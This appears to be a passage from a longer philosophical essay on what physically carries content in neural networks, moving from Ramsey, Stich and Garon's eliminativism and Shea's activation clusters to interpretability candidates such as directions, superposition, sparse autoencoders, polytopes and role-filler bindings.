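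### From shared weights to no beliefs

The argument from these networks to eliminativism, the view that beliefs do not exist, has four steps:

1. Common sense takes beliefs to be separate states with contents, each of which can cause behaviour or further beliefs while others stay idle.
2. In a network like A, no separate state or part carries any one proposition, so it makes no sense to ask whether that proposition played a role on a given occasion.
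3. If such networks are the best theory of human memory, that theory contains nothing that beliefs could be.
4. In that case there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released.

Ramsey and colleagues illustrate step 1 with Inspector Clouseau. A butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and on the common-sense view, there is a fact about which he used.

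The conclusion is conditional on human memory being like Network A, and they thought it too early to tell whether it is. They also restricted the argument to networks that researchers offer as theories of psychology, because a network could instead implement a memory that does have separate entries.

Ramsey and colleagues add that psychologists treat people who believe that dogs have fur as a genuine group they can generalise about. Networks A and B both hold this information, and so would countless others trained on slightly different lists, but Ramsey and colleagues find nothing in the weights that all these networks share. This is Mace's problem of re-identification, but in a system where the researchers know every physical detail.

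Some critics reject step 1. Bogdan denies that commonsense psychology assumes any definite architecture of the mind. He thinks it is a social practice for gathering and sharing information about other people, in which case no discovery about weights could refute it. Others reject step 4. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares the case to quantum physics, which doesn't vindicate our ordinary view of tables and chairs but doesn't show that there are none. William Lycan was willing to give up large parts of the commonsense theory of belief and still say that the word "belief" refers to some information-bearing inner state. Ramsey, Stich and Garon reply that by this standard phlogiston exists too, since we could say that it was oxygen all along and that early chemists were wrong about its properties. They admit that there is no general rule for deciding when the objects of a discarded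 theory don't exist, so it is a judgement call.

These replies may defend the existence of beliefs, but they don't identify a vehicle for them. To do that, a critic has to attack step 2, perhaps by suggesting that the network does store propositions separately, but in a code nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the addresses could erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument. They reasonably put the burden of proof on the critic, but this means that step 2 depends partly on nobody having found such a code so far.

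A more specific suggestion is that the activation patterns are separate even though the weights are not. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each sentence produces its own four values, which define a point in a four-dimensional state space. Ramsey and his co-authors object that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. A network, however, has only one activation pattern at a time and loses it when the next input arrives.

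They are right about stored beliefs. But the objection does not rule out an activation pattern as the vehicle of whatever the network is processing now. Memory researchers likewise distinguish a dormant engram from the activity during recall.

A stored belief might be the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern, as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even when it is dry. A disposition lasts, but the same weights underlie all of the network's dispositions, so Ramsey, Stich and Garon see no way for the one about the hotel to be active while the one about the train is idle. Their example is too simple to establish this, because Network A takes in one sentence and gives one verdict, and never draws a conclusion from something it has stored. A network that reasoned in several steps might produce its hotel pattern while reaching one conclusion and its train pattern while reaching another,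 and then Clouseau's question would have an answer.

### Shea's clusters

Nicholas Shea also looks for vehicles in the activity of hidden units. Researchers had often assumed that each hidden unit represents something, and tried to find out what by listing the inputs that activate it. Shea thinks this was a mistake. The inputs that activate a unit are often a ragbag, so the unit's content becomes a long string of alternatives. An untrained network with random weights also has units that respond to some ragbag of inputs, and by this method they would have contents too, although nobody has any reason to think so. (More recent researchers have moved away from single units as well, many of them towards directions in state space, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*.)

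Shea's own proposal, in his thesis and then in the 2007 article, is that the vehicles are clusters of points in a hidden layer's state space. To find them, a researcher would do the following:

1. Train the network until it classifies most of the training samples correctly.
2. Keep the weights fixed, present the samples again and record the hidden layer's activation vector for each.
3. Drop the samples that the network still gets wrong.
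4. Measure the distance between every pair of remaining points, and group together points that are close to one another and far from the rest.

Distance matters because of how one layer affects the next. Suppose a hidden layer has two units, and a unit in the next layer multiplies their activities by 2 and −1 respectively and adds the results.

| Point | Activity of the two hidden units | Sum in the next layer |
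|---|---|---|
| P | (0.80, 0.20) | 1.40 |
| Q | (0.82, 0.19) | 1.45 |
| R | (0.20, 0.70) | −0.30 |
| S | (0.90, 0.40) | 1.40 |

P and Q are close together, so their sums are almost the same, while R's is very different. Training a classifier means getting it to give the same output for samples of the same kind, even when their input codes are far apart. Bringing those samples closer together in the hidden layer can help with this, and researchers have often found clusters there after training.

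The best-known example is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce English text. They paired each point in the hidden layer with its nearest neighbour, then paired the pairs, and so on, until they had a tree. The two main branches were vowels and consonants. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) mention in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that the hard "c" was next to "k" further down the tree. The network's task was to produce the individual sounds, and it arrived at the division into vowels and consonants during training, as an intermediate step.

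### New inputs and mistakes

Shea argues that these clusters are representations, rather than just a convenient summary of the activity, because they explain how a network can give correct answers for samples it wasn't trained on. A new sample has a new input code, so the network can't have stored the answer for that code. But if the sample's activation vector falls into an existing cluster, the next layer will treat it much as it treated the training samples there. This gives the correct answer only if the new sample resembles those samples in some way that matters for the task. Shea concludes that the cluster represents this shared property.

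A cluster represents that the current sample has a certain property. This property must be common to the samples in the cluster, distinguish them from the samples in other clusters, and be relevant to the properties that the output represents. For NETtalk, the property would be *vowel* for one cluster and *consonant* for the other.

Shea supports this with a well-known failure that the researchers never published. They had trained a network to tell photographs containing camouflaged tanks from photographs without any, but it did badly on a new batch. All the original photographs with tanks were taken in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, and the network had picked up on the light, which the training samples shared but which was irrelevant to tanks.

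Because a cluster's content comes from the samples that formed it, a later sample can fall into the wrong cluster. Suppose NETtalk was given the word "rhythm" for the first time, and its response to the "y" fell among the consonants. The hidden layer would then represent a vowel as a consonant, and the network would probably mispronounce the word, though it might still get the sound right if a later step happened to cancel the mistake. Shea accepts both possibilities. This counts in his favour, since we would learn little about the hidden layer from a theory that couldn't distinguish an error there from an error in the output.

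The account depends on the output already having content, which in these networks comes from the people who trained them. Shea suggests that in animals, evolution or learning from reward could provide that content instead.

Shea also thinks that clusters remove one motive for eliminativism, because *vowel* and *consonant* are ordinary contents, unlike the strings of alternatives that the older method produced. But the argument from Networks A and B was that stored beliefs have to be separate, lasting causes, not that the networks' contents were strange. A cluster lasts in that a trained network will keep sending similar samples to the same region, but it affects the next layer only while the network's activity is in that region. Shea has therefore proposed a vehicle for the judgement that a network is making now, but the knowledge it isn't using is still spread across the weights.

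### Where does a cluster end?

Shea accepts that clusters may have vague edges, and says this does no harm if there are clear cases. But often the number of clusters is in doubt. Suppose that six samples produce activity levels of 1, 2, 4, 5, 12 and 13 in a layer with one unit. If we group neighbours that are no more than 1 apart, we get three clusters, {1, 2}, {4, 5} and {12, 13}. If we allow gaps of up to 2, the first four samples form a single cluster. A tree like NETtalk's leaves the same choice open, since we could cut it near the top to get vowels and consonants, or lower down to get much smaller groups. Mace calls this vehicle indefinity, and it occurs here even though we know every activity level.

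How much the choice matters depends on the version of the proposal. On the radical version, all the points in a cluster count as the same vehicle, like all the low voltages in Egan's adding device, so the description leaves out differences within a cluster. On the modest version, the basic vehicles are the activation vectors at the centres of the clusters. Every other vector is a combination of these and takes its content from them, so two points in the same cluster can still be different vehicles.

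NETtalk is a problem for the radical version because the network has to pronounce "a" and "e" differently, so the next layer must respond to differences within the vowel cluster. A description that mentions only *vowel* and *consonant* leaves out information the network needs. Shea recognises the general problem and says that anyone who adopts the radical version must then accept several levels of vehicles, with smaller clusters inside larger ones. That seems reasonable for NETtalk, where both levels correspond to something in the sounds of English, but it means giving up the idea that each state of the layer belongs to one vehicle. The modest version keeps all the detail, but almost every input then produces its own vehicle, which makes it harder to say what two networks share.

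Distance is also an imperfect guide to what the next layer does. Shea claims that nearby points will get similar treatment whatever the weights are, but large weights can separate them. P and Q in the table above differ by only 0.05 in the next layer. If the weights were 200 and −100 instead, their sums would be 140 and 145, and a unit that switched on at 142 would respond to Q but not to P. S is ten times as far from P as Q is, yet it has the same sum as P, so by Drayson's criterion that unit would group P with S before grouping it with Q. Shea knows that a network can bring distant points together. He argues that only closeness ensures similar treatment, which is true as long as the weights aren't too large.

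Shea suggests a refinement that takes the weights into account. The researcher would measure how strongly the next layer responds to small changes at each point in the state space, and mark where that response changes sharply. Clusters on the same side of such a boundary might be merged, and a cluster that straddles one might be split. This brings Shea closer to Drayson's view. However, the researcher has to choose how sharp a change must be to count as a boundary. Shea advises aiming for a reasonable number of regions and considering what contents the resulting clusters would have.

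That advice bears on Egan's claim that researchers can identify vehicles without specifying their contents. Shea thinks that in networks researchers have to work out vehicles and contents together, and that a grouping is justified partly by the useful contents it allows. He adds that once researchers have found the clusters, they can describe each one purely as a region of the network's state space. Egan could accept this, since she has always allowed content to help with discovery. A case where two groupings fit the network's behaviour equally well, and only the neatness of their contents favours one, is harder for her to accommodate.

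Clusters also don't suit networks whose units feed back to one another, because the activity keeps changing after the input has arrived. Shea takes the vehicles in these networks to be attractors, which are patterns or paths that the activity tends to settle towards, so a vehicle can be a process as well as a state. One such network is the one that researchers trained to imitate monkeys judging coloured dots, with its lines of states.

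### Comparing networks of different shapes

The philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed that concepts are similar when they have similar positions in a state space. This raises the question of whether two networks with different numbers of units could ever share a concept. In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that the proposal works only within a single space. They argued that to compare two people's concepts, we would first have to know that their spaces have the same dimensions, with the same meanings, but sameness of meaning was what the theory was supposed to explain.

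Laakso and Cottrell replied with a measurement that ignores the dimensions and compares only the distances between points. Suppose a network has two hidden units, and its activation vectors for red, orange and blue are (0, 0), (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4). The distances are 0.3 between red and orange, 0.4 between red and blue, and 0.5 between orange and blue. Suppose a second network has three hidden units, and its vectors for the same colors are (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). Its distances are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Each is twice the matching distance in the first network, so the two sets of distances have a correlation of 1, the highest possible, even though the networks have different numbers of units.

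They applied this to networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, which gave 196,251 distances to compare for each pair of networks. In their first experiment, every network had three hidden units, but the researchers coded the colours in four ways. Three of the codes were versions of the light intensities at 12 wavelengths, and the fourth was the sample's number in a list arranged by colour. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks that used the same code but started from different random weights, above 0.8 between networks that used different versions of the intensity code, and somewhat lower between these networks and the ones that used list numbers.

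The second experiment used networks with 1 to 10 hidden units and only two codes, intensities at 61 wavelengths and a variation on the list numbers. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

| What they compared | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Networks with 3 to 10 hidden units, all using intensities | 0.934 |
| Networks with 3 to 10 hidden units, all using list numbers | 0.934 |
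| Networks using intensities and networks using list numbers | about 0.3 |
| Hidden layer and its own input, using intensities | 0.232 |
| Hidden layer and its own input, using list numbers | 0.333 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that networks of different sizes can arrange the same samples in nearly the same way. The last two show that the networks didn't simply copy the arrangement from their inputs. Laakso and Cottrell also conclude that networks with different "sense organs" can represent the world alike, but the evidence for this is weaker. Two of the three intensity codes were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of them. When the codes were really different, the correlation in the second experiment fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely cause but didn't test this.

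The experiments answer the claim that networks of different shapes can't be compared. But Fodor and Lepore also argued, as Shea reports, that adding a unit to a layer adds a dimension. If each dimension has a meaning, this changes every content in the layer, just as *wet and drinkable* differs from *wet and drinkable and H2O*. Shea replies that this assumes each unit has its own meaning. If the vehicles are clusters, a layer of three units and a layer of ten can both have a cluster for red.

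This reply seems right, but it relies on Shea's account of vehicles as well as on the measurements. For Shea, two clusters have the same content if they represent the same property, regardless of their distances from other clusters. Two networks could therefore share their contents but get a low score, because both have clusters for all five colours but arrange them quite differently. This may have happened with the two codes in the second experiment. Two networks could also get a high score without having clusters, since their points could be spread out evenly and still have matching distances. The score also depends on the researchers knowing which sample produced each point. If one network sorted colours and another sorted smells, the distances alone couldn't show that they were about different things.

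Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, object to replacing sameness of content with similarity. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" isn't true of a comatose Nixon. A landscape with a tiger in it can look very much like one without, and an animal's life may depend on telling them apart. Things are also similar only in particular respects, and it can matter which ones. This is a serious objection to anyone who concludes from a correlation of 0.934 that "red" has almost the same meaning in two networks. Shea largely avoids it, because he uses distances to find the vehicles and then assigns contents that can be exactly the same.

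Later work suggests that colour was a favourable case. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the method to many more networks. Those that classified colours again developed consistent arrangements, which matched people's judgements of how similar colours are. The arrangements in networks that classified faces could vary from one network to another, and sometimes didn't reflect any intuitive similarity between the faces.

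Neuroscientists now use the same basic idea, called representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with artificial networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that it can mislead researchers about mechanism. The earlier example of the three odours shows one way this could happen, since the distances between them stayed the same while a downstream neuron could no longer tell them apart.

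## What interpretability researchers mean by a feature

Researchers who study today's language models look for features and seldom talk about vehicles. They use "feature" to mean at least three things: a property of the input, a structure inside the network, and an entry in a dictionary that a second network has learned. Of these, only the structure inside the network could be a vehicle.

In a well-known example, Templeton and colleagues found a component of a language model's activation vectors that encoded the Golden Gate Bridge. When they emphasised this component, the model kept bringing up the bridge (recounted in McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*). "The Golden Gate Bridge feature" could mean the bridge that a text mentions, the component in the model, or the dictionary entry that researchers label with the bridge's name.

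The word's history adds to the confusion, because in machine learning generally a feature is a variable in the data, such as a person's height in centimetres. Duede (2023) uses the word this way in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples of interpretability researchers who switch between meanings. In a 2020 paper on circuits, Olah and colleagues write that "Features are connected by weights", which puts features inside the network. But they also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", and these features are outside the network.

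Researchers who use "feature" to mean something inside the network still disagree about what it is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions in state space and the nodes of a circuit as candidates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, deliberately leaves open what form a feature takes. It defines a feature as a geometric structure in state space that helps to predict whether a concept is present and that causally affects how the network expresses it.

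### Single units

The simplest candidate for a vehicle is a single unit. A unit would be a good candidate for the vehicle of *blue* if it were active whenever the word "blue" appeared and near zero otherwise, and if changing it made the output more or less blue. Researchers have found units somewhat like this, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a unit in an image classifier that responds to dogs' noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT-2 Medium that responds to commas in lists and to adjectives such as "small" and "tired".

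If these units were the vehicles, their contents would be the miscellaneous collections that Shea complained about. In 2023, Duede doubted there was enough evidence to say that a network's units, layers or weights represent individual aspects of its subject.

### Directions

The linear representation hypothesis proposes that concepts correspond to directions in state space. In its strong version, an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions:

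h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here h is the activation vector, each φ is the direction for one concept, and each α is a number measuring how strongly that concept is present. In the weak version, only some concepts are represented this way.

The two-unit layer that received the darkness and speed of a spot fits the formula exactly. Unit A held the darkness plus twice the speed, and unit B held the darkness alone, so the activation vector was darkness × (1, 1) + speed × (2, 0). A spot with darkness 2 and speed 1 gives (2, 2) + (2, 0) = (4, 2).

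In that layer, speed pushes the activity along the direction (2, 0). But one unit in the next layer has weights of 1 and −1, so it computes A − B, which is always twice the speed, whatever the darkness. The next layer therefore reads speed along (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the direction in which speed is written. The linear representation hypothesis uses one direction, φ, for both writing and reading a concept. Adding φ to the activations h should change the behaviour accordingly, and the projection of h onto φ (found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results) should roughly measure how strongly the concept is present. Writing and reading need the same direction only if the concept directions are all at right angles. Otherwise there are two candidate vehicles for speed, even in a layer with two units.

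Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version. Researchers can often detect a concept with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activity levels trained to predict the concept, and can often change a model's behaviour by adding a single direction to its activations. The survey also lists many counterexamples to the strong version.

### More concepts than units

A layer can have only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has units, so a layer with two units has room for two. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks encode far more concepts than this by using directions that are nearly at right angles. These directions interfere with one another, but a network can often remove the interference.

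A layer with two units can have three concept directions, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). Projecting this vector onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The next layer can set the negative values to zero, which leaves 1, 0 and 0, the original strengths of the three concepts.

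| Concepts present | Activation vector | Three readings | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First at 1, second at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| First at 1, second at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works well when only one concept is present at a time. When two are present, the recovered strengths are wrong and a weak concept can be missed. When all three are present, the layer shows no activity. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together. It also makes units polysemantic, since the first unit's activity changes with each of the three concepts.

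However, polysemantic units are not proof of superposition. Barez and colleagues cite a finding by Lecomte and colleagues that units can become polysemantic even when there are enough for every concept to have its own. Barez and colleagues still regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Turning a layer around

Another reason to doubt that single units are vehicles applies even to a layer without superposition. In a purely linear layer, which only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results, we can rotate all the activation vectors and rotate the next layer's weights to match without changing any output.

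For a spot with darkness 1 and speed 1, the activation vector was (3, 1), and the unit with weights (1, −1) computed 3 − 1 = 2. Rotating both vectors a quarter turn anticlockwise changes the activations to (−1, 3) and the weights to (1, 1), and the unit still computes −1 + 3 = 2. The result is unchanged for every input and every rotation because (WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh, where h is the activation vector, R is the rotation and W is the matrix of the next layer's weights.

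A realist could correctly reply that the rotated network is a different network and that the original still has its own units. But the next layer in the original responds only to weighted sums of those units, so by Drayson's criterion the axes for A and B are no more important than any other pair of axes.

Most layers also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, and this breaks the symmetry. ReLU, a common one, turns negative activity into zero and leaves positive activity unchanged. It doesn't affect (3, 1), so the next unit still computes 2. But it turns the rotated vector (−1, 3) into (0, 3), so the next unit computes 3. The units' own axes now affect what the network computes, and researchers call them a privileged basis.

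In transformers, the networks behind current language models, the best candidate for a feature's vehicle can differ from one part of the network to another. Transformers process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. No operation singles out the residual stream's axes. Transformers also contain blocks that apply a nonlinear function to each unit, which makes a single unit there a more plausible vehicle.

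A purely linear layer allows rescaling as well as rotation. We could double A's activity and halve the weights that read it, and the outputs would stay the same. But the directions for darkness and speed would change from (1, 1) and (2, 0) to (2, 1) and (4, 0), and the angle between them would shrink from 45 degrees to about 27. So the network's behaviour doesn't always depend on the angles between directions.

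### Learning a dictionary

If the vehicles are directions, researchers need a way to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions. Researchers first collect activation vectors from one place in the network they are studying. The SAE then handles each vector h in two steps:

1. The encoder computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary, z = ReLU(W_in h + b), where W_in contains learned weights and b contains learned constants. Most strengths should be zero.
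2. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following sum as small as possible, averaged over many activation vectors:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the strengths, weighted by λ, which researchers choose. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as the layer has units.

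If λ is 0.1, a dictionary with an entry for the second of the three directions above, (−0.5, 0.87), can reconstruct that vector using a strength of 1, which gives a penalty of 0.1. A dictionary with entries only for left, right, up and down needs 0.5 of left and 0.87 of up, which gives a penalty of 0.137. Both reconstructions are perfect, but training favours the first because its penalty is lower.

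The penalty also distorts the result slightly, an effect researchers call shrinkage. With the better dictionary, the sum is smallest when the strength is 0.95 instead of 1, because the lower penalty outweighs the small error. One alternative, the top-k SAE, avoids shrinkage by keeping only the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero.

Researchers then label each entry by examining the inputs that activate it most. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "feature" for the SAE's unit itself. As the title suggests, the label may not match everything that activates the unit.

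A dictionary entry is part of the SAE, not of the network under study, which would run the same way if nobody had trained an SAE on it. At most, the entry points to a direction that the network uses. The training objective rewards accurate and economical descriptions of the activations, which is some reason to think a good dictionary describes a real pattern in Dennett's sense. But the objective does not depend on what later layers do with the activations. One reader of *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* considers this the subtler ambiguity in "feature", since some researchers identify features by their local statistics and others by their effect on the whole computation.

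SAEs also look only for directions. If the vehicles have some other form, an SAE will still return a list of directions.

### Regions with flat sides

Philosophers had already proposed that the vehicles might be regions of state space, such as Shea's clusters. In Wiles and Ollila (1992), the overlap between neighbouring regions represented conjunctions in networks that had to combine properties in a visual scene.

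In *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, Azhar (2014) defines the regions by what the network does next. A polytope is a region with flat sides, in any number of dimensions. Townsend explains the idea with a hidden layer of two units and one output unit, which computes 2 × the first unit's activity + 3 × the second's + 0.3. The sign of the result indicates which of two classes the input belongs to. The line where the result is zero divides the state space in two, and each side is one vehicle.

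Azhar assigns content by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a network sorts five triangles and five circles into two regions but puts one circle in with the triangles. For each class and region, we multiply the probability that they occur together by the base-2 logarithm of that probability divided by the product of their separate probabilities. In the region with the five triangles and one circle, the result for triangles is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / (0.5 × 0.6)), or about 0.37, and the result for circles is about −0.16. That region therefore represents *triangle*, and the circle in it is an error. Azhar applied the method to three groups of networks with different architectures and could assign contents even where the networks made mistakes.

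These boundaries are less arbitrary than the edges of a cluster, because the network's output depends on them. But they divide the layer only as finely as the output does. NETtalk's division into vowels and consonants would disappear, because the network's outputs were individual sounds.

Black and colleagues use much smaller polytopes, which are regions of the space where the network is linear. A flat boundary separates the inputs that turn a ReLU unit on from those that leave it off, so two units divide the space into four regions. The number of regions grows exponentially as units are added, so they propose that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes that transform their inputs in similar ways. That group would be one vehicle, though researchers would have to choose how similar the transformations must be.

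This view explains why multiplying an activation vector by a constant can change which concept it represents. When Black and colleagues scaled up a layer's response to a picture of a cougar, the classifier called it a cheetah. If only direction carried meaning, scaling would change only how strongly a concept was present. But scaling can push some later units over their thresholds and not others, which changes the direction of the activity in later layers.

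They predicted that networks would place more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and confirmed this in the classifier InceptionV1. The difference was small, but it grew in later layers and was absent from an untrained network. They also predicted that the classifier would change its answer where boundaries were dense. This was less well supported, because the answer also changed in places with few boundaries. They also found many directions that kept a single meaning across polytopes. Their results therefore limit where a direction can be trusted to keep its meaning, but they don't show that directions are the wrong candidate.

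### Circles and other curves

Days of the week show why a network might use a curve. If it placed Monday to Sunday along a straight line, Sunday and Monday would be furthest apart, even though Monday follows Sunday. If it gave each day its own direction at right angles to the rest, all the days would be equally far apart, and the distances between them would not show their order. On a circle, each day is about 51 degrees from the day before and the day after, and "three days later" is always a turn of about 154 degrees.

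The vehicle could then be the whole circle, with the days as its possible values, or each of the seven points could be a vehicle. A dictionary doesn't settle this, because more than one would work. Seven entries, one per day, would reconstruct every day with one entry active. The three directions from the superposition example would also reconstruct every point on the circle, with no more than two active. How later layers use the vector could settle the question. They use the circle as a whole if they compute "three days later" by rotating whatever vector they receive, and they use seven points if they test for each day separately.

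Barez and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues and by Wurgaft and colleagues among the evidence against a purely linear code. The forum post *One axis and two features* describes a small example, a puzzle network that learned to detect eight properties. It reports that seven had their own directions in a 64-dimensional layer, and the sign of the projection onto each direction showed whether the property was present. The network encoded the eighth by distance, so every dividing line left both yes and no cases on one side. The example shows that a trained network can use both codes in one layer, but not how common this is in language models.

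### Relations between vectors

Every candidate so far has been a property of a single activation vector, such as its direction or position. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that transformers represent some content in the relations between vectors.

His argument depends on how attention works. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. It turns each token's vector into two shorter vectors, a query and a key. The dot product of one token's query and another token's key determines how much information passes between the two tokens. With a query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 1), the dot product is 3 + 2 = 5. If we rotate both vectors by a quarter turn, they become (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and the dot product is still 2 + 3 = 5. Every number in both vectors has changed, but the head does the same thing because it uses only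 the relation between them.

On this view, one vehicle would be the relation between two particular vectors, and neither vector would carry the content alone. Mallory requires that some operation in the network use the relation, which rules out many relations that researchers can measure. For instance, when Laakso and Cottrell compared the distances between colours, the network processed one colour at a time, so nothing in it could compare its vector for red with its vector for blue. By contrast, a transformer holds the vectors for all the words of a sentence at once, and attention compares them.

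Mallory argues from the architecture rather than from an experiment. The argument establishes that the network uses these relations, but showing that a relation between two vectors represents a relation between the things those vectors stand for would require examining particular attention heads.

### Roles and fillers

Word order is a problem for the view that features are directions. If a sentence's vector were just the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. Two papers from August 2026 test a solution that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. His solution combines each word (a filler) with its position (a role).

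Let *cats* be (2, 1), *dogs* be (1, 3), *subject* be (1, 0) and *object* be (0, 1). To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each number in the first by each number in the second. *Cats* as subject gives (2, 0, 1, 0), and *dogs* as object gives (0, 1, 0, 3). Their sum is (2, 1, 1, 3). If we swap the animals, we get (1, 2, 3, 1), so the order is no longer lost. The papers let a further linear transformation stretch and rotate the result:

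h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the binding operation, each f is a filler and each r is a role.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, then fitted this formula to the networks' activation vectors. When they replaced the real vectors with the formula's, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. They also tested the formula on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It accounted for over 90% of the variation in the vectors of models built to represent sentences, but for three language models they could establish only that it accounted for more than 60%. McCoy and colleagues edited a language model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving *clever* from the subject to the object. The model then behaved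 as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

One vehicle might be a bound pair, such as *cats as subject*, with a separate direction for each pair. Zhang and McCoy's sentences used 77 occupations, each as subject or object, and five verbs, which would need 159 directions. The formula needs only 82 fillers and three roles. Unlike a list of separate directions, it also makes predictions about pairs it wasn't fitted to. McCoy and colleagues fitted it to sentences in which *scientist* never appeared as the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which *scientist* was the subject. That is good evidence that the network reuses fillers and roles as parts. But the researchers chose the roles and fillers, and Zhang and McCoy used sentences with a fixed pattern, so it is less clear what the parts would be in ordinary text.

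### Parts of the weights

All these candidates are in a network's activations. Mallory distinguishes the contents of activation vectors from the contents a network stores in its weights. Townsend reports that the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie think the pattern of weights itself resembles the task.

The difficulty is deciding how to divide the weights into parts. In the layer that received darkness and speed, A's weights were 1 and 2 and B's were 1 and 0. We could divide these four weights by the unit they lead to, with one part for A and one for B, or by the input they come from, with one part for darkness (1 and 1) and one for speed (2 and 0). Both pairs of parts add up to the same layer. Removing the speed part stops speed from affecting the network and leaves the effect of darkness unchanged, whereas removing A's part disrupts the effects of both. So a vehicle could be a part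 of the weights that can be removed without disturbing the rest of what the network has learned.

The eight weights in Ramsey's Network B that mattered only for "Fish have eggs" come close to this. Barez and colleagues describe newer designs that make such parts easier to find. Some train networks to have few active weights, and others use learned transformations as the basic units instead of patterns of activity.

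### Rivals or different grains

Several of these candidates are compatible. A circle lies in a plane that two directions define. Within a single polytope, Black and colleagues' view is identical to the view that features are directions. A bound pair of role and filler is also a direction, and the role-and-filler formula describes how these directions are related. Zhang and McCoy derive linear probes, SAEs and other standard tools from this formula, and the versions they built from it performed about as well as the usual ones. Tools that seem to find different features may therefore be describing the same structure at different levels of detail.

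But these accounts are not always compatible. If scaling a vector changes its meaning, a direction alone can't be the vehicle. If a network handles *scientist* correctly in a role that was missing from the data used to fit the formula, a list of unrelated pairs is incomplete. The weights are a different physical part of the system from the activations, so describing the weights is not a finer or coarser way of describing the activations.

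Mallory concludes that language models have more than one kind of vehicle. Directions, relations between vectors, and contents in the weights may have different formats. Some vehicles stand for things arbitrarily, as certain codes for tokens do, while others mirror the structure of what they represent. He compares this to natural languages, which contain both words that refer to objects and sentences that can be true.

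Mallory's pluralism allows a network to contain many kinds of vehicle, but it is still a form of realism, since the architecture determines which vehicles exist, whatever researchers want. Williams and colleagues defend a different pluralism. They deny that a network must have one true decomposition, and think researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose, so the best one can change with the question.

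Under Mallory's pluralism, we don't have to choose between directions and relations when they carry different contents, but the view helps less when several structures could be vehicles of the same content. Barez and colleagues use refusal as an example. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request, but other structures that affect refusal, such as curved surfaces, may exist elsewhere in the model. All of them might be vehicles of *refusal*, or one might be the vehicle and the others its causes and effects.

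## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features each time

Re-identification is easier to test in an artificial network than in a brain. Researchers can train two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same network activations, changing only the seed, a number that determines an SAE's random starting weights. They can then check whether the two dictionaries contain the same directions. If the dictionary entries correspond to vehicles in the network, changing the seed should make little difference.

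### When two entries count as the same

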